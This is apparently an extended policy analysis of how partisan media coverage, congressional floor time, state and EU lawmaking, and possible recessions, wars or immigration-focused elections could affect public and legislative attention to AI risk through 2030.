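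| Risk | Left-biased outlets | Right-biased outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse by malicious actors | 36.2 | 43.1 |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 24.9 | 36.1 |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 36.7 | 25.7 |
| Misinformation | 21.6 | 20.8 |

Right-biased outlets wrote more about discrimination than left-biased ones did, but they often meant discrimination against conservatives. They reported fears that the government would use AI to suppress conservative speech, or that chatbots favored left-wing news sources. Left-biased outlets covered algorithms that denied mortgages to people of color, and a pregnant woman whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition error. Both audiences could therefore approve of a call to stop biased AI but disagree about what a specific rule should prohibit.

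In their coverage of AI system failures, left-biased outlets concentrated on weak guardrails and other limitations, while right-biased outlets wrote more about human extinction and loss of control. Conservative readers may therefore be at least as familiar with catastrophic AI risk as liberal readers, which would be encouraging for people worried about that risk.

The study is a limited guide to 2026 because it ends before Trump's second term and most of the data center campaigns. Strongly right-biased outlets supplied only about 460 articles, and the researchers could retrieve just 17.5 percent of the links they had selected, partly because of paywalls. Coverage doesn't divide simply into left and right, since moderately right-leaning outlets mentioned socioeconomic and environmental harm more often than any other group (40.2 percent).

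### What party conflict would gain and cost

Broad agreement on AI rules makes it hard for advocates to get attention, because journalists have little to report and candidates have little to gain. A conflict between the parties would bring attention but could turn half the country against the rules.

The 2026 polls show that agreement on AI may count for little in an election. In a webinar covered by Mills, Brent Buchanan of the Republican polling firm Cygnal said AI ranked last among the reasons for people's votes in his post-election survey, at 1 percent. But when his firm asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, voters put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies.

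Data centers, the one AI subject on which Newsweek's scorecard found Congress divided by party, got much more campaign attention. The conflict may have attracted the attention, or candidates may have created the conflict by advertising on an issue that already angered people. Either way, the election gave journalists a contest to cover. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) covered both Democratic victories and industry-funded groups that had struggled to turn their money into wins.

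Climate policy shows that a party can also pass a law once its supporters care enough. In 2022 Democrats passed the Inflation Reduction Act, the largest American climate law, without any Republican votes. But in 2025 Republicans cut back many of its clean energy tax credits, again without votes from the other party. Climate was once less partisan. In 2008 the former Republican Speaker Newt Gingrich appeared in a television advertisement with the Democratic Speaker Nancy Pelosi, calling for action on climate change. Three years later, while running for president, he called his appearance a mistake.

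The Civil Rights Act is a precedent for legislating on an issue before the parties take opposing sides. A larger share of Republicans than Democrats voted for it in both chambers, and it has outlasted many changes of government. Years of protest had forced the subject onto the agenda, and southern Democrats fought the bill bitterly, but the conflict divided the parties internally.

AI already divides Republicans. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a Republican budget bill, after Republican governors and senators joined the opposition. The Conversation reports that many Republican candidates in the midterms distanced themselves from unrestricted data center construction despite Trump's support for it. They had good reason to, since 44 percent of people supporting Republican candidates told Pew they disliked leaders who backed data centers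 nearby, and only 14 percent liked such leaders. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, said in a webinar that Democrats and Republicans differed little in the places that voted for restrictions.

Disputes within a party can make news too. A Republican governor who defies the president over AI may interest reporters more than a Democrat who does, because the governor is taking a greater risk. For advocates of AI rules, such conflict looks more useful than a fight between the parties, since it brings coverage without leading Republican voters to think that their side opposes regulation. But it may be hard to sustain, because a popular president can threaten to support primary challengers against dissenters, and Democrats have little reason to share credit for an issue that helps them win seats.

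### Attaching AI to immigration

ICE's use of AI lets journalists cover AI and immigration in the same story. In 2025 the agency agreed to pay the software company Palantir about $30 million for ImmigrationOS, a system that helps officials select people for deportation and track them. Agents also began to use Mobile Fortify, a phone app that identifies people by their faces. If agents detained a citizen because the app misidentified him, a report on the case would cover both an AI failure and an immigration dispute.

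Immigration would probably get most of the attention. People can argue about whether agents should have stopped the man without discussing how the app works, and many who support deportations would take criticism of the software as an attack on the policy. The likely remedies are warrants, limits on ICE or better accuracy tests, none of which would affect the most powerful AI models. In Gallup's polls, the share of people naming technology didn't visibly rise in February when the share naming immigration did, though Gallup would probably count a complaint about ICE's software under immigration.

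Disputes about visas for technical workers have drawn attention away from AI, even when they began with it. In December 2024 Trump chose the investor Sriram Krishnan as an adviser on AI policy. The activist Laura Loomer attacked Krishnan's support for admitting more skilled immigrants, and Elon Musk defended H-1B visas, which American companies use to hire foreign specialists. The resulting argument over who should get American jobs split Trump's supporters for days. When AI comes up in visa debates, people often cite it as a reason to admit more engineers so that the United States can beat China, an argument that also supports faster AI development.

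Immigration and AI can also be rival explanations for unemployment. Persily has met skilled programmers at Stanford who worry that AI will replace them. If one of them can't find a job, a politician who campaigns on immigration will say that companies hired foreigners instead. If the programmer believes this, he will probably support tighter visa rules and be less interested in rules for AI.

Surveillance may be a better link, because it worries people on both sides. Participants in Buchanan's focus groups asked whether data centers would expand surveillance, and right-biased outlets had already warned about government misuse of AI. Conservatives who fear censorship and liberals who fear ICE could both support limits on the government's use of AI, but those limits wouldn't necessarily restrict the companies that build the models.

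## Competition for legislative time

Limits on government surveillance or on AI developers usually need a law, and the leaders of Congress decide which bills get a vote. Diario Libre's *El Congreso de EE. UU. menos productivo en más de medio siglo* (2026) reports that by early October 2026 the Congress elected in 2024 had passed 119 of about 19,000 bills. Since so few bills pass, one can't assume that a war or a spending fight crowded out a particular AI bill. Its opponents may have had the votes to stop it.

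### Where the limits bind

*The Politics of Attention* (Jones and Baumgartner, 2005) describes two ways in which a government processes problems. Committees work in parallel, so one can discuss farm subsidies while another discusses AI. The full chamber works serially, because it can debate only one bill at a time and its leaders can handle only a few difficult negotiations at once. In the public-arenas model's terms, Congress has a large carrying capacity in committee and a small one on the floor.

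AI bills reached that bottleneck in 2026. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor by September 17. Committees approved them during the war with Iran, so the war evidently didn't stop members from working on AI.

Congress is also passing fewer laws. Pew Research Center's *So Far, the 119th Congress Is Among the Least Productive* (2026) counts "substantive" laws, which spend money, change permanent law or have some other practical effect. Between 1987 and 2008, two-year Congresses passed an average of 306 such laws before Election Day. The average since then is about 151, and the current Congress had passed 109 by mid-October 2026.

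These counts exaggerate the decline, because Congress now puts many measures into a few very large laws. An advocate with a small bill therefore has good reason to attach it to one that has to pass, such as the annual defence bill. This saves floor time, but a few negotiators may then decide whether the provision stays in.

The more opposition a bill faces, the more time it needs. The House can pass a bill after 40 minutes of debate if two-thirds of those voting agree. The Senate can pass one in minutes if no senator objects. If even one does, the majority leader usually needs 60 votes to end debate, and the procedure can take most of a week. Leaders then have to decide whether the bill matters more than the nominations or spending bills they could take up instead. Opposition can therefore cause a bill with majority support to run out of time.

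### Three attempts to override state laws

The main AI fight in Congress in 2025 was over preemption, the use of federal law to override state law. House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into that year's budget bill, which needed only a simple majority in the Senate. The House passed the bill by one vote in May. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for it, later said she hadn't known it contained the moratorium.

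The Senate's 99–1 vote to remove the moratorium overstates the opposition to it, because senators had been negotiating a shorter version until the day before, and many voted for removal only after the talks collapsed. Still, the moratorium didn't fail for lack of time, because it was already part of the most important bill of the year.

House leaders then considered adding preemption to the defence bill, but dropped the idea in early December after members of both parties objected. Lau, Tolentino and colleagues (2026) report in *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the bill became law with other AI provisions, which cover how the military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI systems.

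On December 11, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. The order created a Justice Department task force to challenge those laws in court and barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* reports that several steps the order called for had stalled by spring, including the Commerce Department's list of offending laws.

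The third attempt, a bipartisan House proposal in June, offered federal safety rules in exchange for preempting state AI laws (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). In July, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as drawn from the Great American AI Act.

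Unlike the data center bills, the FRONTIER Act deals directly with catastrophic AI risk. It covers only companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They would have to publish how they manage risks, hire independent auditors and report serious incidents. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). In return, states could not impose new obligations on developers in those areas.

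### What used up the calendar

Spending fights took a lot of Congress's time in both 2025 and 2026. In autumn 2025, a spending fight closed much of the government for 43 days, and the House held no votes from September 19 to November 12. A year later, Congress was again behind on its spending bills. The Indian Express' *US Congress lame-duck session explained* (2026) reports that the House had passed three of the 12 annual bills and that none had left committee in the Senate. Congress passed a temporary measure to fund the government until December 11.

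The election further reduced the time available for legislation. The House left in mid-September 2026, cancelling nearly two weeks of votes so that members could campaign, and both chambers planned to be away for all of October, according to Associated Press' *Data Center Bill Falls Short in Senate as Lawmakers Take Final Votes* (2026). CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reports that a group of House Democrats had asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the recess until lawmakers passed AI safeguards. House leaders chose to give the time to the campaign while eleven AI bills were waiting, so the calendar only partly explains the lack of action.

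Congress made time for data centers. The House passed the Ratepayer Protection Act on September 16, a day before Saxena reported that the eleven AI bills were still waiting. Senate Republicans held a vote on it on September 30, one of their last before the election. In this case, public attention to electricity costs seems to have determined what reached the floor.

But public attention wasn't enough to pass the bill. CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs* reports that it got 57 votes, three short of the 60 needed. Its sponsor, Jon Husted, had earlier tried to pass it by unanimous consent. The Democrat Martin Heinrich proposed that the Senate instead pass his own bill, which had mandatory rules, and a Republican objected. Democrats wanted tighter rules, but they also knew that passing Husted's bill might help him keep his seat. The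 election had put data centers on the agenda, but it also gave each party a reason to block the other's bill.

The table separates shortage of time from opposition as far as the record allows.

| Measure | What happened | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium on state AI laws, 2025 budget bill | Senate removed it, 99–1 | Opposition |
| Preemption, 2025 defence bill | House leaders dropped it | Opposition |
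| Eleven AI bills, summer 2026 | No floor vote by September 17 | Leaders' priorities |
| Ratepayer Protection Act, 2026 | House passed it, 417–3; Senate blocked it | Opposition |
| FRONTIER Act, 2026 | Trahan began rewriting it in November | Time at first, then disagreement over state laws |

The label for the eleven bills is the least certain. Leaders often leave a bill off the schedule because they have counted the votes and doubt it will pass, so some of the eleven might have failed even if there had been floor time for them.

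The war doesn't appear in the last column. It might still have mattered by distracting leaders in the spring, but none of these measures visibly failed because of it. Spending deadlines and the election, which recur on a fixed schedule, took up more of the legislative calendar.

### The session after the election

The old Congress returned on November 9 for a "lame-duck" session, in which defeated and retiring members can still pass laws. *GOP Congress faces funding deadline, farm bill by year's end* (Shutt and Miranda) describes a five-week schedule with room for government funding, the defence bill, a farm bill, college sports and faster construction permits. It lists no separate AI bill.

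The war clearly took up time in this session. NPR's *Congress is coming back to Washington. Here's what to expect* (2026) describes the defence bill as caught up in the politics of the Iran war. The House was also likely to vote on impeaching the defence secretary, partly over the military campaign.

Democrats also had good reason to wait, because they would control both chambers in January. Rodell Mollineau, a Democratic strategist, said there were things they "would be happy to kick down the road" (Walker, 2026, *Republicans' final weeks in power may be consumed by fights*). When a bill runs out of time in December, its opponents may therefore have delayed it deliberately.

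Republicans had the opposite incentive on AI. Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reports that Obernolte and other House Republicans hoped to pass one of the summer's AI bills before January 3. The bill would have written the government's AI testing center into law, with $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. Any bill that hasn't passed by that date expires, and its supporters have to reintroduce it in the new Congress.

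The political scientist John Kingdon argued in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that major policy changes become possible when people recognise a problem at the same time as a workable proposal is available and the political mood is favourable. He called these moments policy windows. They can open on a schedule, as when a law needs renewing, or after a crisis, and they usually close soon.

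The problem came from a scandal over suspected Chinese spying, over which Nvidia's chief executive lost his job for 11 days. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) describe the consequences in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Newly released records showed that the government had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 advanced chips to Chinese buyers, though none had shipped by May. Members of Congress already had at least four bills on chip exports, and they could attach the text to the defence bill. Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both supported adding restrictions.

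The outcome was still undecided on December 1, but the episode shows why Congress can consider some AI proposals even when its calendar is full. Chip limits fitted the subject of the defence bill and could use time Congress had already set aside for it. An audit requirement for American developers would have been harder to attach, and no comparable scandal had put it in the news that month.

Data center costs returned to the Senate's agenda as part of a bipartisan permitting bill. On November 9 the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance the bill, which would also direct federal energy regulators to protect households from those costs, according to Crowell & Moring. NPR still expected the final decision on permitting to wait until the new term.

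### The Congress that sits from January 2027

Lau and colleagues report that the Democrats' Senate total had risen to 56 by December 1. Democrats would still need four Republican senators to end debate on an ordinary bill. If Trump vetoed the bill and every member voted, overriding him would take about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. The Cato Institute expects the White House to resist broad AI rules and thinks narrower ones, such as limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, have a better chance.

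AI will also have to compete for the new majority's time. *Lame-Duck Congress Faces a Shutdown Deadline* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) lists four priorities that Jeffries, who is expected to become Speaker, has repeatedly named: reversing cuts to Medicaid, ending the Iran war, ending Trump's tariffs and renewing health insurance tax credits. AI is not among them. This doesn't prove that he will neglect AI, but it suggests that bills on the four priorities will come first if time runs short.

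Jeffries had not ruled out a special panel on AI. In November, some incoming committee leaders lobbied against one because it could take subjects away from their committees. A panel would give AI regular hearings and a dedicated staff, which are worth having. However, congressional committees had already approved eleven AI bills in one summer, and a panel couldn't add floor time.

Members of Congress have many AI proposals to choose from. Crowell & Moring lists bills to require an emergency shutdown capability, to ban superintelligence, to make developers liable for hacking by AI agents, and to protect workers. A member with little time for AI can't support all of them equally, so AI proposals compete with each other as well as with tariffs and Medicaid.

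More public attention to AI risk and a new majority led Trahan to revise the FRONTIER Act. The revision would let states keep laws that are stricter than the federal one. It would also require disclosure and audits when a company uses AI systems to build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by December 1, and Trahan might go ahead without him. The revised bill would be stronger, but without Republican support it would be less likely to become law before 2029.

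Hearings and subpoenas avoid most of these obstacles. Committees can use them at the same time as other business, and the president can't veto them. Democrats and outside groups already want to investigate how companies handle safety incidents.

### States and the European Union

American states passed AI laws while Congress did not. State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, about 12 percent, according to a technology trade group's count cited by Broadband Breakfast. The 50 state legislatures have their own leaders and floor time, so they can keep passing bills when a spending dispute in Washington closes the House for weeks.

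California's governor signed a law on the most capable AI models in September 2025, two days before the federal shutdown began. The law requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. Illinois banned AI systems from providing therapy that August. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, the AI safety law that Alex Bores sponsored, in December, days after Trump's order against state AI rules.

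Congressional delay therefore helps opponents of preempting state AI laws. In Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026), Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom says of preemption that "the longer you wait, the harder it gets". Each new state law gives more officials a reason to defend it. People who want strict rules might prefer a distracted Congress to one that passes a weak national standard.

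States can also weaken their AI laws. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026, while Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department were suing over it. The privacy group EPIC said the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

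The European Union had time to legislate on AI, and its AI Act of 2024 set duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, and the EU has since delayed them until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The Commission presented the change as part of a plan to make European companies more competitive. Another reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies needed to comply weren't ready.

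European lawmakers spent months working to delay their own AI rules, so they were not neglecting the subject. A rival issue, the economy, had changed how they defined the problem. In 2024 they mostly treated AI systems as a possible danger to citizens, but a year later many of them treated the rules as a burden on business. Measuring only how much legislative time AI received would not reveal this change.

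### Who gains when attention fades

There is good evidence that governments respond more to public opinion on prominent issues. Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips, in *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), compared opinion and law on 39 policies in the American states. State policy matched majority opinion only about half the time, but more often on issues that got more attention. Most Americans favour stricter AI rules, so on this evidence those rules would become less likely if the issue got less public attention.

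In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper studied the rules on hostile company takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. When voters paid little attention, politicians had little to gain by learning the subject and left it to people who knew it, mostly company managers and their lobbyists. Managers usually got the rules they wanted. When an issue became prominent, politicians could win votes by opposing the managers, whose expertise then gave them less influence.

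The 2025 moratorium fits this theory well. It passed the House with little notice and failed once it drew attention. Few voters are likely to have followed the dispute, but attention from governors, attorneys general and campaign groups was enough to defeat the moratorium. A war that dominates the news may have little effect on people who are paid to read AI bills, so even if the public lost much of its interest in AI, opponents of regulation might still be unable to legislate unnoticed.

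AI also differs from Culpepper's takeover cases in that AI companies don't all want the same rules. Anthropic supported California's 2025 law, and both Public First and Leading the Future have received money from the AI industry. Even when voters aren't paying attention, a legislator may still hear from well-funded groups on both sides.

Low attention can give independent experts more influence too. In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) examined 74 opinion articles about AI published in leading Swedish newspapers up to October 2023. Sweden's parliament was relatively quiet on the subject, and academics led the debate with 31 articles, while politicians wrote only 14. However, companies also filled some of the gap, writing 15 articles and co-writing four more with academics. Writing opinion articles is also a much less direct way to influence law than drafting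 it.

California offers a closer comparison, between two AI bills by the state senator Scott Wiener. The first, in 2024, would have required safety testing and made developers liable for some catastrophes. Hollywood actors, AI companies and members of Congress joined a national argument about it. The governor vetoed it, then asked a group of academics for advice. Wiener's next bill followed much of their advice and became law in 2025 with far less publicity. But it also demanded much less of companies, which may explain its success better than the lack of publicity does.

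Agencies can sometimes act without a bill. By spring 2026, the federal AI testing center had begun signing voluntary agreements with developers to check models for dangers such as help with chemical weapons, according to National Law Review. Specialists can run these tests regardless of the news, and a safety researcher in the agency may get more done in a year than a campaigner outside it. But a company can leave a voluntary agreement, and few people outside the field would notice if it did so during a war or recession.

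## Prospects through 2030

The record of past recessions and wars is long enough to estimate the chance of new ones by the end of 2030. To crowd out AI risk, these events would also have to hold public attention long enough to affect policy, which is less likely than a recession or war occurring.

### The chance of a recession

A committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organisation, decides when American recessions begin and end. NBER's *US Business Cycle Expansions and Contractions* lists 12 that have begun since October 1945. A recession can begin only while the economy is expanding, so the calculation counts only months of expansion. The 12 completed expansions lasted a total of 770 months. The current one had lasted 80 months by December 2026, assuming it hadn't already ended.

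r = 12 / (770 + 80) = 0.0141 per month

P = 1 − e^(−r × T)

Here r is the average monthly rate at which recessions begin, and T is the number of months ahead. January 2027 to December 2030 is 48 months, which gives a 49 percent chance that a recession begins in that period.

The formula assumes that the risk is the same every month and that the next four years will resemble the past 81. But recessions have become rarer. Eight began in the 357 months of expansion up to 1981, and four in the 493 months of expansion since. The earlier rate would give a 66 percent chance of a recession starting in the next four years, and the later rate 32 percent. Even if the rate had never changed, 12 recessions are so few that the 95 percent range for that chance runs from about 30 to 69 percent.

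If no recession begins by the end of 2030, the current expansion will have lasted at least 128 months, as long as the longest on record. Five earlier expansions reached 80 months. But the economist Glenn Rudebusch found in 2016 that post-war expansions were no more likely to end as they got older.

Forecasters were fairly optimistic about 2027. *The seeds of the next recession are being sown in today's booming economy* (Pringle, 2026) reports that a New York Fed model put the chance of a recession before October 2027 at 12.4 percent. *November Survey of Professional Forecasters on GDP Growth* (Chinn, 2026) also describes a low probability of negative growth. The formula gives a 16 percent chance of a recession in any 12 months. Using the New York Fed figure for 2027 and the formula for the next three years lowers the chance of at least one recession by the end of 2030 only from 49 to 47 percent.

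Such forecasts can change a lot within a year. In Bankrate's *The U.S. economy is slowing* (2025), economists gave a 39 percent chance of a recession by September 2026. The economy instead grew at a rate above 2 percent in each of the first three quarters of 2026. One-year forecasts are a poor guide to 2029, although the lack of a recession doesn't prove that the 39 percent forecast was wrong.

### The chance of a war that dominates public concern

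The same method works less well for wars, because few have dominated public concern and the choice of which to count is a judgment. Since 1945, there have been three wars or attacks that at least four in ten Americans named as the main problem: Korea, Vietnam and the attacks of September 11, 2001. Three in 81 years gives a 14 percent chance of another beginning in the next four years, but with so few cases the 95 percent range is about 3 to 35 percent. A lower threshold that added the Gulf War and the Iraq War would raise the estimate to 22 percent.

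The war with Iran falls far short of this threshold, since only 13 percent of Americans named it or war in general at its peak in April 2026. It could still escalate, and a calculation about new wars doesn't cover that possibility. IT-Online's *Chief economists expect global economy to stabilise* (2026) reports that 97 percent of chief economists in a World Economic Forum survey named geopolitical conflict as a likely source of uncertainty over the next year. But they were thinking of the economy, and a conflict can disrupt trade without dominating opinion polls.

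### The chance that a rival lasts

A recession can hold public attention long after it officially ends. NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure* notes that most recessions are brief but a full recovery can take much longer. The 2001 recession ended in November of that year after eight months, but Pringle reports that the economy kept losing jobs until the summer of 2003. The share of Americans naming an economic problem peaked in May 2003.

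Gallup's series since 2001 covers three recessions. Economic concern was still above its earlier level a year after the first two began, but not a year after the 2020 recession began. A recession would have to begin by the end of 2029 to hold attention for more than a year by the end of 2030, and the formula gives a 40 percent chance that one will begin by then. If two-thirds of recessions hold attention that long, the chance of one doing so by the end of 2030 is about 27 percent.

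| Rival | Chance it begins by the end of 2030 | Chance it also holds attention for over a year by then |
|---|---|---|
| Recession, rate since 1945 | 49% | 27% |
| Recession, rate since 1982 | 32% | 17% |
| War that dominates public concern | 14% | 10% |

The last figure assumes that all such wars hold public attention for over a year, as the three in the count did. If wars and recessions were independent, the chance of at least one lasting rival for attention would be between a quarter and a third. The chance would be somewhat lower if a war could cause a recession through oil prices, because the two would then be more likely to occur together.

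Americans' concern about immigration rose twice between 2020 and 2024, and another rise by 2030 would not be surprising. Pew Research Center's *Appendix* (2026) shows the share who call illegal immigration a very big problem rising from 28 percent in June 2020 to 48 percent in April 2021, and from 38 percent in May 2022 to 51 percent in May 2024. The second rise lasted, with the share at 47 percent or higher from June 2023 to February 2025.

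Prices already compete with AI risk for public attention, and probably will for some time. In NABE's *Economic Policy Survey* (2026), nearly 95 percent of the business economists surveyed expected inflation to stay above the Federal Reserve's target until at least the second half of 2027. But inflation would have to worsen to draw more attention away from AI risk than it already does.

### Elections and the dates of AI laws

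Some competition for attention follows a calendar that everyone can see in advance.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 1, 2027 | New York's RAISE Act takes effect |
| August 2, 2027 | EU deadline for general-purpose AI models released before August 2025 |
| December 2, 2027 | First group of delayed EU duties for high-risk systems |
| August 2, 2028 | Second group of delayed EU duties |
| November 7, 2028 | US presidential election |
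| November 5, 2030 | US midterm elections |
| December 31, 2030 | Deadline in the EU's 2024 law for older AI in its large border and visa databases |

Deadlines give journalists a reason to write about AI even during a war or recession. They also give companies a reason to ask for more time, and a weak European economy in 2027 would strengthen their case.

Congress will have the most time for difficult bills in 2027 and 2029, when there is no national election. A crisis in spring 2027 could therefore hurt an AI bill more than the same crisis in October 2028, when most members will be campaigning anyway.

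### Four cases compared

The table gives the likely effect of four events on AI risk, with the confidence in each estimate in brackets.

| Case | News coverage | Unprompted concern | Prompted importance | Legislation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short war | Falls for weeks (high) | Too low to show a change (high) | Little change (moderate) | Short delays (moderate) |
| Long recession unrelated to AI | Falls for a year or more (moderate) | Stays very low (high) | Falls somewhat (low) | Costly rules stall (moderate) |
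| Downturn blamed on AI | Rises sharply (high) | Rises, though partly recorded as unemployment (moderate) | Rises (high) | More on jobs than on dangerous models (moderate) |
| Election dominated by immigration | Falls during the campaign (moderate) | Stays low (moderate) | Little change (moderate) | Little in Congress that autumn, but states continue (high) |

### A short war

Within about two weeks of the start of the war with Iran, 29 percent of voters named foreign policy or Iran as the most important issue (Caldwell, 2026). In late October, the war was still among voters' top three priorities, along with the economy and healthcare (Saad, 2026). Even a limited war can stay important to voters for months after it stops dominating the news.

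Coverage of AI would probably recover sooner than that, because AI companies would keep releasing products. Kalashi and colleagues cite research in which attention to climate change fell at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic and then moved back toward its earlier level. In their own Bluesky data, however, attention to other political topics had not recovered by the summer.

Congressional committees kept approving AI bills during the Iran war, so a similar war would mainly threaten decisions that have to be made in a particular week, such as whether to open an inquiry into an accident.

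An early sign of this case would be a return to the pre-war number of AI stories that don't mention the war within three months. If coverage were still low after six months, when the war had faded from the front pages, the effect would be more serious than this estimate allows. Another bad sign would be committees cancelling AI hearings without rescheduling them.

### A long recession unrelated to AI

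The next recession could hold more attention than the 2020 one, because the government may do less to replace lost income. In the World Economic Forum survey, 69 percent of economists called government spending and tax relief the main source of economic resilience since 2020, but only 28 percent expected them to play that role over the next year. Pringle reports that Michael Pearce of Oxford Economics told clients the next American downturn will be "deeper and more painful" because the government has less money to spare.

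Pew Research Center's surveys suggest that people's ratings of other problems can fall during a crisis, even when they are free to rate every problem highly.

| Very big problem (%) | Sep 2019 | Jun 2020 | Apr 2021 | May 2022 | Jun 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affordability of healthcare | 66 | 57 | 56 | 55 | 64 |
| Illegal immigration | 43 | 28 | 48 | 38 | 47 |
| Federal budget deficit | 53 | 47 | 49 | 51 | 56 |

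Worry about illegal immigration recovered within ten months, while worry about healthcare took about three years. The crisis may not have caused all of the drop. Pandemic border restrictions temporarily reduced migration, and Gallup found average worry across its list of issues at a record low just as the pandemic was starting. Worry about climate change held up in 2020, so these figures only tentatively suggest that AI's prompted importance would drop somewhat.

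Costly rules would fare worst in Congress, but audits are easier to defend than some other costly rules. They cost AI companies money but, unlike a carbon tax, don't visibly raise a family's bills.

The Sahm rule could give an early sign of a recession. It is triggered when the three-month average of the unemployment rate rises at least half a percentage point above its lowest level of the previous 12 months. Pringle reports readings of zero for September and October 2026. To see whether a recession reduced attention to AI, researchers could check whether the share of voters who tell Pew that AI is very important to their vote falls from 44 percent, and whether searches about AI safety fall most in the states where unemployment rises most. Kahn and Kotchen compared states this way for global warming.

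A recession in the next few years may be linked to AI. Pearce's concerns include the debt that finances AI, and NABE's economists were giving the same risk more attention. The Business Times' *Wall Street sees US growth slowing in 2027 as AI boom fades* (2026) describes a plunge in AI share prices as a danger to the growth that banks expect in 2027. People explaining a downturn would therefore have several reasons to mention AI.

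### A downturn blamed on AI

Companies often reorganize their staff during a downturn, when they have to cut costs anyway. Pearce therefore expects much of the labor market's adjustment to AI to happen during the next one. For example, an oil shock could start a recession, and employers could then use software instead of rehiring some of the workers they laid off. Public blame for the job losses might then shift from the oil shock to AI.

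*More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad 2026) reports that 27 percent of workers worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year. Pew found that 36 percent of Americans considered unemployment a very big problem in April 2026, up from 25 percent in February 2025, although the unemployment rate was only about 4 percent. Most of that rise came from Democrats, so opposition to the president may explain much of it.

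David Mericle, Goldman Sachs' chief US economist, does not expect faster job losses from AI until at least 2028, according to The Business Times. If he is right, job losses could accelerate in a presidential election year. Candidates would then have a strong reason to talk about AI, mostly as an employment issue.

The clearest sign of growing public attention to AI would be a new Gallup category for it, because that would mean enough people were naming AI to justify one. Another sign would be more employers citing AI as the reason for layoffs, though they may have other motives for blaming it. If none of the bills that respond to layoffs also include safety testing, this attention will have done little for efforts to reduce catastrophic AI risk.

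### An election dominated by immigration

Immigration could return as the top issue in the 2028 presidential campaign. It was the second most important issue for Republican voters in the 2026 exit poll, according to CBS News (2026).

The 2024 campaign is the best guide to what would happen to AI policy if other issues dominated public attention. Mentions of immigration in Gallup's poll reached a record that February, yet Colorado passed its broad AI law in May, and California's legislature passed an AI safety bill that the governor later vetoed. State legislators evidently had time for AI while the national campaign focused on other issues.

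Members of Congress and their staff think about which votes will help them in the next election. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staff which issues would matter most to voters in the midterms. Only 6 percent put AI or data centers in their top three, compared with 18 percent for immigration and 93 percent for the cost of living. The staff may have been right, since very few voters put data centers first. If members and staff think in 2028 that voters care mainly about immigration, they will have little reason to spend that autumn on an AI bill.

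The larger effect could come after the 2028 election. A president who won on immigration would probably ask Congress to deal with it first in 2029, one of the years with the most time for legislation. The resulting bill could also include AI provisions, though safety advocates might not want them. The 2025 budget bill paid for a large expansion of immigration enforcement, and House Republicans used the same bill to try to block state AI laws.

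Signs of this case would include more than 20 percent of respondents naming immigration in Gallup's open-ended question for several months of 2028, and moderators leaving AI out of the presidential debates. A candidate who raised AI only to discuss visas or competition with China would draw attention to it without helping the case for stricter rules. If states also passed fewer AI laws than in 2026, the estimate in the table would be too optimistic.

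### Why AI might do better than climate change

Climate change lost a great deal of attention during the financial crisis and the pandemic. AI has some advantages that climate change lacked, including more frequent novelty, which helps an issue hold public attention. AI companies regularly release systems that can do something new, whereas a climate scientist may have to wait years for a finding that surprises the public.

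Many people also use AI at work, and 97 percent of the economists in the World Economic Forum survey expected its use to grow over the next 12 months. People who use AI at work can be aware of it without reading about it in the news. And if a war fills a newspaper's foreign and defence pages, its education reporter can still write about students cheating with AI, and its business reporter can still write about AI companies.

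Each of these advantages could turn out to be a weakness. Familiarity can make people less worried, because someone who has used a chatbot for years without harm may find it hard to believe that a later system could be dangerous. Coverage of a product launch focuses on what the model can do and what it costs, and may not mention risk. Reporters who cover different subjects will also define the problem differently, as business reporters did with StarLink.

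The remedies for catastrophic AI risk are also hard to explain, because few people can picture an independent test for deception in a model the way most can picture closing a coal plant.

AI will probably keep more coverage in a crisis than climate change did. This is much less certain for catastrophic AI risk, which gets less coverage from daily use and product launches. A researcher could check this in the next crisis by counting all stories about AI and, separately, those about losing control of it. If the total held steady while stories about losing control declined, the continued coverage of AI would not have helped the people who worry most about it.
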